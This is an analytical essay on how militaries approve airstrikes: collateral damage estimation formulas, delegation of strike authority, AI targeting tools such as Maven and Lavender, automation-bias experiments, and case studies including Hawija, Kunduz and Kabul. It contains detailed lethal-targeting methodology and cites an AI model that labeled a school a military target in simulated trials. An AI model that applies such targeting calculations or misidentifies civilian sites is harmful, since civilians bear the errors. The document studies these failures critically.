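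Reviewing the targets that software flags as possible errors needn't overwhelm the analysts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the software flags eight of them along with 5 percent of the correct ones. Analysts would have about 58 targets to examine. At an hour each, ten analysts could finish in a day, which is a small amount of work to keep eight wrong targets off the list.

Central Command has moved in this direction. On September 22, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg, described dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its reviews of planned targets. Maven still can't correct the official databases by itself, so if analysts drop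 a target because of a warning but nobody corrects the entry, the mistake remains for the next person or program that uses it.

Just Security warns of the opposite effect, in which software "laundered" an old error by giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. A commander looking at a fresh ranking on a screen may not realize that it rests on a record from 2013, though an analyst who opened the record could see its age. Speed adds to the problem, because staff who use AI to process ten times as many entries also pass on ten times as many wrong ones and have less time to look at each. Oliverio reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 similarly said AI leaves people less time to intervene.

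AI models can also misjudge what a building is. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (IBTimes UK, November 18, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labeled a primary school in Iran a military target in 69 to 72 percent of simulated trials run by the evaluation company Vals. One school in a simulation can't establish a general error rate. But if the extra check in the earlier example missed 70 percent of errors instead of 20, it would leave 95 wrong entries in the list instead of 27. Simply comparing the list with a map of schools might work better than asking a language model for its judgment.

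Checking the target list against public maps would have limits, because the maps omit some schools and an army could label a barracks as a school to protect it. An analyst should therefore re-examine any target that matches a school on the map, but shouldn't treat the absence of a match as proof that a site is military.

The most serious difficulty is that commanders bypassed warnings already in the databases, according to Cohen's sources. A more specific message, such as "possible school", would be harder to ignore than a notice that data is old, but a commander in a hurry could still ignore it. A force could instead have the software hold any flagged target until an analyst has examined recent evidence from outside the record. For a fixed site like the Minab compound, the delay would do little harm. If a commander overrides the hold, the system should record the commander's name, the warning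 and the reason for going ahead.

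## Rules of engagement and who may approve a strike

A target can be on an approved list for years before anyone orders a strike on it. Rules of engagement determine who may give that order, which could be the President, a general, a colonel or an air controller in the field. Delegating this authority is the third approval point. A commander usually does it before a particular target comes up, so the decision has to be based on general features of a strike, especially how many civilians it might kill.

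### How engagement authority moves down

In the US system, the President and the Secretary of Defense issue rules for each operation and say which commanders may approve which strikes. A regional commander, such as the head of Central Command, can pass some of that authority to a task force commander, who can pass part of it further down. Each of them can also keep some decisions for themselves. For example, a general might let colonels approve attacks on vehicles in open desert but require his or her own approval for every attack in a town.

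In most cases, the type of target and the collateral damage estimate determine who may approve a strike, according to the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for Pentagon lawyers. "Sensitive" targets go to the President or the Secretary of Defense for approval. A target usually counts as sensitive because the estimate is high, but either official can also designate a target as sensitive because of the strategic risk.

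Coalitions add another approval. In Afghanistan, US rules applied to strikes by US aircraft, while other rules applied to strikes by other coalition aircraft. Countries in a coalition often appoint a red card holder, an officer who can veto the use of their country's aircraft. One strike may then need approval from two countries that don't have the same information.

Self-defense is an exception to these approval rules. Troops under attack may fight back without waiting for a general, and no superior has to delegate that right to them.

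### The estimate, step by step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the most detailed public account of the estimate. An August 2026 Joint Chiefs training syllabus cites a July 2024 version of this instruction, so some details may have changed.

An analyst first confirms that someone has identified the target and that the rules allow an attack on it, and checks whether it also has a civilian use. The analyst then draws a hazard area around the target, with a radius that allows for the weapon's effects and the likely error. This error combines how far a bomb may land from its aimpoint with how far the target's recorded position may be from its true one. The total is the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 6 and 8 meters give a total of 10 meters.

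If nothing civilian lies inside the hazard area, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise the analyst goes to the next level, which normally shrinks the area by restricting the weapon or how the crew uses it.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional US weapon | Under a 10 percent chance of seriously wounding an unprotected person standing in the open |
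| 2 | A precision-guided weapon | The same |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze setting | The same |
| 4 | For bombs, an explosion underground or inside the target | Under 1 percent structural damage to nearby civilian buildings |
| 5 | The weapon chosen earlier, with civilians still at risk | A maximum number of expected casualties |

Level 5 is the only level at which the analyst counts people. For each civilian building or open space affected, the formula is:

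casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

Regional commands supply tables of how many people to expect in places such as homes, schools and shops by day, by night and during special events. For a building near the target, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the hazard radius and 0.25 if it lies only in the outer half. The analyst adds any known human shields and rounds up.

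The estimate is then compared with the noncombatant casualty cut-off value, a number in the rules of engagement. If the estimate is at or below the cut-off at some time of day, the target is "5 Low" and the force may strike only at that time. If the estimate is always above the cut-off, the target is "5 High" and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated it.

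Suppose a real drone workshop stands near a three-story apartment block with 5,000 square feet on each floor. The hazard area covers 40 percent of the block, or 6,000 square feet, all in the outer half of the radius, where the casualty factor is 0.25. The tables give two people per 1,000 square feet by day and five by night. The estimate is therefore 6 × 2 × 0.25 = 3 casualties by day, which is below the cut-off of five, and 6 × 5 × 0.25 = 7.5, rounded up to 8, by night, which is above it.

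| What changes | Day | Night | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 8 | Low, attack by day only |
| Twice as many people live in the block | 6 | 15 | High |
| One corner of the block is in the inner half | 12 | 30 | High |

A colonel might approve the first strike, while the other two would go to Washington for approval. The difference could come from an outdated population table or from moving the aimpoint a few meters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the result as a precise "casualty count", but the rules still use it as an exact threshold for deciding who may approve a strike.

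#### What the estimate leaves out

Analysts using the method assume that weapons work as designed. They don't count passers-by whose presence nobody could predict. They also leave out secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off stored ammunition, because they can't measure or predict them consistently. The instruction's only guidance on secondary explosions is that commanders should keep the risk in mind.

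The estimate also doesn't count people inside a target that staff have classified as purely military. An analyst could correctly have produced an estimate of zero for the bakery that software mistook for a drone workshop, because the eleven bakers were inside the "workshop". The estimate would also have left out the children in Minab if the folder described their school as a naval building. A mistaken identification therefore makes a strike look safer and can send it to a more junior approver. This is a serious weakness because most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to a footnote in the instruction.

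Estimates also go out of date. An analyst whose newest imagery is at least 90 days old must tell the commander about the added risk. Just Security reports that seven weeks passed between one US estimate and a Dutch strike on the building it covered. That delay was within the coalition's limit, but by the time of the strike the Islamic State fighters had apparently gone, and two families were moving out to escape the bombing nearby. The strike killed everyone in the building.

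For urgent targets, an air controller or aircrew can make a quicker "field" estimate and usually report it by voice. The instruction describes this as a degraded form of the method and calls for at least one person in the approval chain to be a certified analyst. Dynamic strikes already leave the least time for checking, so they may also have the roughest estimates.

### What the legal adviser sees

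Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. In the US process, lawyers review nominated targets before a coordination board lists them, and they often advise again just before a commander decides. The adviser doesn't approve the strike, and a commander may reject the advice, though doing so would be hard to explain if the strike went wrong.

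Lawyers mostly work from what other staff have prepared. *Targeting* (2018), a set of talk slides published by ISMLLW, an international society for military law, includes a sample target card for a headquarters. The card gives the weapon, the desired effect and the military purpose of the strike. It estimates 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, and allows an attack only at night. The intelligence entry is "HUMINT/SIGINT", meaning human sources and intercepted communications.

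A lawyer could use this card to ask whether 12 deaths would be excessive for the expected gain. But it doesn't show what the sources reported, how old the reports were or how the analyst arrived at 12. Teaching slides are simplified, and a real folder would hold more. Still, a lawyer who sees only such a card can review the reasoning but has to take the facts on trust.

When an AI writes the summary, the legal adviser should be able to open the evidence behind each number. Useful questions include who counted the civilians, whether anyone looked for people inside the target, and whether the building might contain explosives. A lawyer covering dozens of strikes in a shift may not have time to ask them.

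The legal adviser also has to feel free to object. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top military lawyers, whom he had described as "roadblocks", according to ProPublica. A junior lawyer who saw this might reasonably worry about the consequences of objecting. Lawyers still work in US headquarters, and the firings don't show that any of them approved an unlawful strike.

### When software makes the estimate

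Computers have helped with these calculations for years. Newer systems can also use phone signals or video to estimate how many people are near a target, compare weapons, and recommend a strike to the commander. The commander then gets the estimate sooner, and it looks more certain.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that this could weaken the judgment the law requires. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so an officer has to judge what a particular target is worth in a particular battle and whether that justifies the danger to civilians. Dorsey fears that AI tools will encourage commanders to treat this judgment as a calculation, and that greater speed will leave less room for ethical and legal reasoning. She sees the casualty cut-off as an earlier example of treating the judgment as a calculation.

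Part of this problem is what psychologists call anchoring, in which the first number a person hears pulls later judgments toward it. A commander who reads "expected casualties: 4; limit: 5" may feel that the strike has passed a test, but neither number measures military advantage, and four deaths could still be excessive if the target is a single truck.

Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians. The strongest argument for them is that the existing method is itself a fairly crude model. It may assume that an apartment block is as full as the regional average, even when a drone has just recorded thirty people walking in. A system that detected them would improve the commander's judgment. One argument in Defense Daily, a trade publication, is that better models could correct estimates in both directions, so that commanders would drop some strikes that are more dangerous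 than they look and approve some that are safer than they look.

Dorsey's objection is much stronger against software that assesses whether a strike is proportionate than against software that counts people. An estimate that about thirty people are in a building is a factual claim that investigators can compare with what they find afterwards, whereas calling a strike proportionate involves a value judgment that someone has to defend. Commanders should use software for the count if it performs better than the tables, and should see a range as well as a single figure. They should still write down in their own words why the target is worth the expected harm.

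Automated casualty estimates need particular care because they can determine who approves a strike. If the software in the earlier example estimates three casualties when it should estimate six, the colonel gets the wrong number and the decision doesn't go to anyone more senior. Errors near the cut-off therefore matter more than average accuracy. One simple safeguard is to refer a strike to a more senior approver if the top of the estimated range exceeds the cut-off, even if the best estimate doesn't.

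### Casualty cut-offs and the war on Islamic State

A casualty cut-off determines who must decide on a strike but doesn't tell them how to decide. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that air commanders in the invasion of Iraq needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them. Commanders may have sent him only their best cases, but the figures give little reason to think that more senior approvers are stricter.

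Civilian casualty cut-offs in later wars were sometimes as low as zero. The Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without a cut-off or something similar, nothing forces a discussion of how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon says its process for estimating casualties is rigorous and regularly updated, but a good estimate doesn't establish who has the authority to decide.

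Cut-offs also have a drawback, because an officer may come to treat a number meant to trigger a second opinion as an allowance. The legal test and the duty to reduce the expected harm still apply in full below the cut-off.

During the war against Islamic State, the US-led coalition moved authority over strikes down the chain of command in steps. Until 2016 the head of Central Command had to decide whether to accept the risk in strikes that might kill civilians. The coalition then gave that decision to the commander of its task force or his deputy, a change its spokesman called "incremental", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. By early 2017, officers advising Iraqi troops near the front could call in some strikes without clearance from the headquarters in Baghdad.

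There were good reasons to lower the approval level. Iraqi soldiers were fighting street by street in Mosul, and an adviser a mile away could know more about a building than a general in Florida. But in one week of March 2017, ProPublica recounts, US strikes killed around 50 people at a mosque in Syria, 40 in a school full of displaced families, and more than 100 sheltering in a building in Mosul. The fighting had moved into crowded cities by then, so these deaths don't prove that the lower approval level was to blame. Testing that would require comparing similar strikes approved at different levels.

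### Talon Anvil and the self-defense route

In late 2021 the New York Times described Talon Anvil, a secret US strike cell that chose targets in the war against Islamic State between 2014 and 2019. Former personnel, many of them anonymous, said that the cell often called its strikes self-defense to avoid a slower review, even when no US troops were in immediate danger. An Air Force officer who had examined the strikes said that by late 2018 the task force that ran the cell was using this justification for about 80 percent of them.

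The rules allowed this because self-defense included protecting allied forces as well as Americans, and responding to "hostile intent" as well as actual fire. Armed men driving toward an allied position several miles away might be judged to show hostile intent, and so might armed men who were simply driving, if the person watching the video was inclined to see a threat.

No army could require a soldier under fire to complete a five-level estimate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the method does not limit the right of self-defense. But a cell that plans strikes in shifts from a control room is not in that soldier's position. If four-fifths of its strikes go through the emergency route, its ordinary approval rules have little effect.

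A commander could detect this by tracking how often each unit claims self-defense and how far the nearest friendly troops were from each target. AI makes such monitoring more important, because software that labels movements as threatening could be used to justify almost any strike. The record should include what the targeted people did as well as the software's label.

### US strikes outside war zones

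Strikes on suspected terrorists in countries such as Somalia and Yemen have had separate rules, and each recent president has changed them. Under Barack Obama's 2013 guidance, officials from several agencies reviewed each proposed target, and the President made the decision if they disagreed or if the target was an American. The guidance also required near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. Donald Trump's 2017 rules let commanders approve individual strikes within plans for each country. Joe Biden brought back White House approval in 2021 and made a version of it permanent in 2022.

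Early in his second term, Trump loosened the rules again. More than a dozen current and former national security officials, nearly all of them anonymous, told ProPublica that his administration had lowered the level of authorization required for lethal force and broadened the categories of people and things the military could target. The number of US strikes in Somalia rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of the new term. An administration that wanted more strikes would probably have carried out more under either set of rules, but delegation removes the delay of seeking higher approval.

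Sending decisions to the White House has limits as a safeguard. A commentary in Common Dreams (2016) criticized the Obama system because the whole process took place inside the executive branch, without a court, even when the proposed target was a US citizen. A president may also know less about a particular house in Somalia than the officers who have watched it for a month. But presidential approval does provide political accountability, because voters and Congress know whose decision it was.

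### Israel's order of October 2023

Within hours of the Hamas attack on October 7, 2023, the Israeli army issued an order that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes putting up to 20 civilians at risk, according to the December 2024 New York Times investigation "Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians". The order also covered strikes on ordinary fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit for mid-ranking officers had usually been far lower, and many strikes had gone ahead only if the officers expected no civilian harm.

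The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the attack, but said that its forces had continued to follow the law and that the war's circumstances were unprecedented. Some of this is persuasive. Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people and was fighting from within a crowded city, so limits from a smaller war might have protected much of Hamas's force. A limit of 20 deaths also didn't oblige anyone to accept that many.

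The same limit applied to targets of very different value. Killing 20 civilians might be proportionate if the target is a commander directing rocket fire, but it is very hard to see how it could be if the target is a low-ranking fighter asleep at home. If officers still weighed each target separately, the order only determined which of them made that judgment, but if they treated 20 deaths as an allowance, it replaced the legal test. The Times reported that in November 2023 the army halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters, which suggests that commanders also saw a problem.

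The limit also depended on an accurate count of civilians. According to the same investigation, the army often estimated how many remained in a building from phone activity in the wider neighborhood. Suppose 60 people normally live in a building and local phone activity has fallen to a quarter of its prewar level. This method gives 15 people, which is under the limit. But if relatives from other districts have moved in and nobody can charge a phone, there may still be 60. A mid-ranking officer would then approve a strike that the army's order reserved for someone more senior. Lavender supplied many of the names on the target lists, so errors in identifying the man could combine with errors in counting his neighbors.

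### Hawija: approving a partner's target

On the night of June 2, 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq. The bombs set off the explosives stored there. The blast destroyed 136 buildings and severely damaged 127 more, according to *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), the summary of a US military investigation. At least 70 civilians died, and the Dutch peace organization PAX puts the toll at 85 or more.

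The United States had selected the target and prepared the estimate. Documents obtained by The Intercept (2022) show that the estimate listed a shed as the only civilian structure likely to be affected. The method did not cover secondary explosions, so an analyst could follow it correctly and still produce a very inaccurate estimate for a building full of explosives. The US chief of targets wrote afterwards that nobody could have predicted such a blast, and that "secondary effects are impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy."

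He may have been right about the size of the explosion, but everyone involved knew that the building was a bomb factory, so there was a risk even if nobody could calculate it. Documents published after a request by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, show that the Dutch red card holder knew before the strike that the damage could exceed the estimate. Airwars also learned that at least one other ally had refused the mission based on the available intelligence.

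An independent commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager gave its report to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) on January 27, 2025. It found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and could not check what the Americans gave them, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). The red card holder had no Dutch military lawyer to advise him. Targets came from the United States and its closest intelligence partners, which do not include the Netherlands, and other countries flew the missions largely on trust. In late 2014, the Dutch military had written a doctrine to address this problem, but it had changed nothing in practice.

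The red card holder had full authority to refuse, and the other ally's refusal suggests that he could realistically have said no. But he had no independent information about the target, which made his approval close to nominal. He still bears some responsibility, because the warning about the estimate gave him a reason to ask what lay around the factory, or to decline until someone could tell him. PAX's *Committee Sorgdrager* reports that the commission concluded the Netherlands should and could have known that people lived in the area. Much of the blame belongs to the officials who sent him to exercise a veto without the staff he needed to do it well.

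The crew provided no further safeguard in the Hawija bombing. The commission found that the pilot had no say, although the defense minister at the time had told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

Reporting after the strike also failed. On the morning of June 3, the Dutch detachment commander answered "no" on a form asking whether he suspected civilian harm, because he had seen no "hard evidence". Within two days, Central Command was reporting confirmed collateral damage. That September, the US investigation concluded that civilian casualties were probable, but that the strike had complied with the law and the rules of engagement. The Dutch public didn't learn for four years that its air force was responsible.

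Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026) reported that the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, went to Iraq in January 2026 and apologized for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". This puts too much of the fault on the intelligence, since the factory was apparently what the Americans said it was. The worse failures were that the estimate left out the main danger and that nobody had given the Dutch the means to notice this when they approved the strike.

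The Netherlands has since placed its own staff in the relevant headquarters, and its new approval procedure brings legal and intelligence experts into every strike decision. Small countries will continue to depend on larger ones for much of their intelligence, but they can insist on seeing the evidence and assumptions behind an estimate. Their red card holders need this information to know when to use their veto, and they can refuse when a partner won't share it. The same applies to an officer who receives a recommendation from software that someone else built.

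### What stays with the person who delegates

Commanders have to delegate strike approval. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces struck about 340 targets a day. One general reviewing all of them around the clock would have had four minutes for each, or 14 minutes if reviewing only the dynamic targets. Colonels who each handled a few strikes could have examined each one much more closely.

When a general delegates the authority to approve strikes to a colonel, much of the legal responsibility passes to the colonel too. If the colonel then makes an honest mistake, as in the bakery case, the general faces at most a charge of dereliction.

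Morally, the general keeps more of the responsibility, because he chose the colonel, set the limit, and decided how many analysts and lawyers the colonel would have. He is to blame for a bad strike if these choices made it likely and he could have known that. He is much less to blame if he gave a capable officer good information and enough time, and the officer didn't use them.

The general is also the only person who can see the total expected civilian casualties. Suppose he lets colonels approve any strike with an estimate of up to five civilian casualties, and over a month they approve 200 strikes with an estimate of three each. Every strike is within the limit, but together they are expected to cause 600 casualties. No colonel considered that figure, so unless the general asks for it, nobody has decided whether the campaign justifies that many casualties.

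The Israeli army had a limit of this kind for a short time. According to the Times, a further order on October 8, 2023, capped the number of civilians that strikes could put at risk across Gaza at 500 a day. The army lifted the cap two days later. An expert the paper consulted worried that officers might have read the cap as a quota. That is a real danger, and it may be better to report the running total to the person who delegated the authority and require a fresh decision when the total passes a set level.

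That person also needs to know how the estimates compare with actual casualties. If strikes with an estimate of three cause six casualties on average, many of them exceeded the limit of five, and the general has in effect delegated far more than he meant to. He should lower the limit or fix the method. If he never asks for this comparison, he can't claim that the limit kept the colonels under control.

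### Can a commander approve a whole class of targets?

A commander could approve a class of targets in advance, such as "any mobile missile launcher in this area", instead of approving each strike. Forces already do something similar with dynamic targets. This saves time when a launcher may fire within minutes, and it lets a senior officer think carefully about the rules before facing time pressure. Software makes the idea more attractive because it can search for everything that fits a description.

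A commander can settle some matters for a whole class of targets. Launchers about to fire on a city are all lawful and valuable targets, and the commander can judge in advance roughly how much risk to civilians would be acceptable to stop one. The commander can also specify the weapons, the area, the hours and the evidence an officer must have.

Other matters depend on the individual target. Someone has to confirm that the vehicle is a launcher and not a water truck, and that no bus has stopped beside it. The duties in Article 57 apply to each attack. Approving a class of targets in advance can't meet them because the facts of each attack don't exist yet.

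When a commander approves a class of targets, how much remains to be checked before each strike depends on the class. A warship at sea is easy to recognize and usually has few civilians nearby, so a commander who approves attacks on enemy warships has made most of the decision. Approving attacks on members of Hamas's military wing in their homes settles almost nothing about a particular strike, because membership isn't visible from the air, families live in the same buildings, and the targets range in value from senior planners to part-time guards. Yet the approval may give the officer on duty the impression that someone senior has already made the difficult judgments.

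A class approval can replace a general's approval of each strike if it has narrow limits, but an officer with current information must still decide on each target. The class approval should also expire after a fixed period, so that the general has to look at the results before renewing it.

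## The final decision to strike

Before an officer with engagement authority decides on a strike, other people have chosen the software, built the target folder, estimated the civilian harm and decided that this officer may approve it. The final decision is the fourth approval point, and officials usually mean this one when they say that a human approves every strike. Unlike everyone earlier in the chain, the final approver has the chance to compare the target with what is there now.

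### What the approver sees and can change

For a planned target, the approver usually works from a summary that lists the target's name and function, where the weapons should hit, the collateral damage estimate and any limits on timing. A lawyer and an intelligence officer may add their views. The approver can refuse the strike, postpone it, ask for a newer image, choose a smaller weapon or restrict the attack to certain hours. Questioning the original identification is much harder, because the analyst who made it may have changed jobs years ago.

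For a dynamic target, the approver typically has live drone video, a map of friendly units, and radio or text messages from analysts and troops. Maven can add its detections and aircraft rankings to the same screen. The video covers a small area from above and rarely shows who someone is. The approver can wait, ask for a wider view or send a second aircraft to look, but the target may move or open fire in the meantime.

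| | Planned target | Dynamic target |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | A summary of the target folder | Live video and messages |
| Age of the evidence | Days to years | Seconds to hours |
| What the approver can change | Whether, when and with what to attack | The same, until the target moves or fires |
| Likeliest mistake | Trusting a record that is wrong or out of date | Misreading what the camera shows |

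### Minutes per target

A simple formula gives the average time available for each target:

review time = (reviewers × minutes on duty) ÷ targets

Ten reviewers each working 12 hours on 1,000 targets have an average of 7.2 minutes per target (10 × 720 minutes ÷ 1,000), including time spent opening the folder, phoning an analyst and taking breaks. If two people must review every target, each has 3.6 minutes. If only one officer has the authority to approve all 1,000, that officer has 43 seconds per target, however many staff help.

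US forces struck about that many targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, but the number of reviewers is unknown. If a planned target was thoroughly reviewed earlier, seven minutes could be enough to confirm that nothing has changed.

A force can divide review time unevenly. If 900 of the targets are well-documented sites that need two minutes each, the reviewers have 54 minutes for each of the other 100. This makes sense if the earlier reviews were good. The school in Minab was on a fixed site that staff had reviewed several times, so a policy like this might have given it two minutes.

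For dynamic targets, the average time available per target over a shift can be misleading. Two approvers who split six targets in ten minutes have a little over three minutes for each, even if they then spend hours waiting.

The shortest review in the public accounts is 20 seconds, described by a user of Israel's Lavender system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds for a review were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Both explanations could be true, since a commander who has already accepted an error rate has less reason to require long reviews.

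### Experiments on following a machine's advice

An approver with plenty of time may still accept a bad recommendation. In 2004, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, described this problem in the task of redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When a computer recommended which missile to send to a new target, people decided faster, partly because they spent less time checking, but they also tended to accept the recommendation when it was wrong.

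Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how well tested and trained the adviser was said to be.

In the survey, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, a tendency that leveled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be. Armed forces may therefore find that a short introduction to a new tool turns a skeptical officer into an overconfident one, but the survey can't show this because it compared different people and did not train anyone.

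*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to kill. A robot then gave its answer, which was random, though participants didn't know this. When the robot's answer differed from theirs, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

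An officer who is right 70 percent of the time should usually defer to a system that is right 95 percent of the time when the two disagree. The participants' mistake was to defer without any evidence that the robot was good at the task. An approver who defers to software without ever having seen its error rate makes the same mistake.

#### Tests with military participants

None of these studies shows how trained soldiers behave with current software. The closest recent evidence is from Kahn and colleagues, who repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country study.

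The cadets were less prone to distorted judgment than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what its reliability justified. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets who agree to take such a survey may be more careful than those who ignore it, and the academy's theme that year was "The Human and the Machine", so the subject was fresh in their minds. The median participant finished in 12 minutes. A major ten hours into a night shift might do worse, or might do better because of years of experience.

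*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, found plenty of skepticism about a robot adviser. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and no participant who received the robot's advice described following it blindly. These accounts are only partly reassuring, because people who defer too much to a machine often don't notice it.

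The robot was also giving moral advice. An officer can distrust a computer's moral advice and still believe its label on a building. If the computer mislabels a bakery as a drone workshop, the officer may carefully weigh the military advantage of destroying it while believing it is a workshop.

#### Better software, less alert reviewers

Accurate software can make the human check worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Some illustrative numbers show why this matters for an approval:

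| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Older software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| Errors caught | 60 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 18 |

The better software more than halves the number of wrong strikes, so a commander would be right to prefer it. But the reviewers now catch only two errors instead of 60, so their approval has become almost nominal. A commander who judges the process by its total error rate would not notice this change.

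People can also err by distrusting a machine that is right. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example, because the ship's Aegis combat system identified the plane as civilian and the crew overruled it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) instead presents it as automation bias, because Aegis displayed the plane with the icon of a fighter jet.

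Decades later, specialists still disagree about whether the crew trusted the ship's systems too much or too little, and the Navy's findings don't fit either account perfectly. The ship's data showed the plane climbing, as an airliner would, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. They had also picked up a military identification code that probably came from another aircraft.

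#### What a laboratory can't reproduce

The people in these experiments knew that nobody would die. They had no commander demanding more targets and no friends under fire, and they had not spent months using the same system. Researchers also chose tasks with known right answers, whereas an approver may not learn for weeks whether a target was correct. These differences probably make real approvers more careful in some ways and less careful in others.

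The tasks were also narrow, in that participants looked at an image and chose a label. A real approver can call someone, ask for another image or refuse until the picture is clearer. The experiments didn't include those options, so they can't show how often officers would use them. They do establish that a person's presence doesn't guarantee an independent judgment, but a particular headquarters would have to measure its own error rate.

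### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

Three real strikes show what approvers can get wrong. Investigators did not blame AI for the first two, so those two strikes also give some idea of how the final decision fails without AI.

| Strike | What the approver believed | Contrary fact | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | The aircraft was aiming at a building held by the Taliban | The building was a hospital on the no-strike list | Headquarters and the hospital's operator |
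| Kabul, 2021 | A militant was driving a car bomb | The driver was an aid worker, and children were nearby | His employer and family; some of it was on the video |
| Barisha, 2019 | A vehicle threatened the raiding force | By a survivor's account, the men were laborers going home | The men in the vehicle |

In the early hours of October 3, 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by the aid organization Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. The attack killed at least 42 people. The US military's investigation and a statement by General John Campbell, then the commander in Afghanistan, describe what went wrong.

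Afghan troops planned to retake a headquarters of their country's intelligence service. The American ground commander who approved the strike could not see that building or the hospital. He relied on a description from his Afghan partners and on what the aircrew told him.

The crew had the right coordinates but had moved to a more distant orbit because they thought someone had fired a missile at them. From there, the coordinates pointed the aircraft's sensors at an open field. The crew looked for a large building nearby that matched the description and picked the hospital. When they later returned to their original orbit, the coordinates led to the correct building, but they kept the hospital as their target.

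The crew also lacked the no-strike list, because they had taken off early without their usual briefing and a failed communications link kept them from receiving it in the air. Their headquarters at Bagram Airfield had the list. About a minute before firing, the crew sent Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to attack, but nobody there noticed that these matched the hospital's.

MSF had given US forces the location days earlier. MSF reached an officer at Bagram by telephone 12 minutes after the firing began. Headquarters and the ground commander took another 17 minutes to realize the mistake, according to Campbell, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

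Crootof attributes this strike and the later one in Kabul partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts so that they fit what one already believes. That explains why the crew kept to the building they had picked, but it explains less well why the staff at Bagram missed the match, since they only had to compare two sets of numbers. Even simple software could do that in much less than a minute and block the attack until someone resolved the conflict.

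The ground commander had the authority to refuse the strike, but the people who told him about the building were mistaken. His approval could have worked as a check only if he had received one fact from Bagram.

### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans, and US intelligence expected another attack.

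The people running the strike had followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours. They believed he belonged to the local branch of Islamic State and was preparing to bomb the airport. They mistook containers that men loaded into the car for explosives. Ahmadi worked for a US-based aid group, and he had been driving colleagues around and collecting water for his family.

His employer could have explained most of his journey that day, but nobody asked. The military also had some of the contrary evidence. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, reported that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer could easily miss it. CNN later reported that the CIA had warned about civilians, possibly including children, seconds before the missile hit.

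The team in Kabul had most of a day, far longer than 7.2 minutes, and used it to gather more details that seemed to fit the original suspicion. Extra time helps if it brings evidence that could show the approver to be wrong, such as from calling someone who knows the car or asking who lives in the house. If the same people watch another hour of the same video, they may only become more certain.

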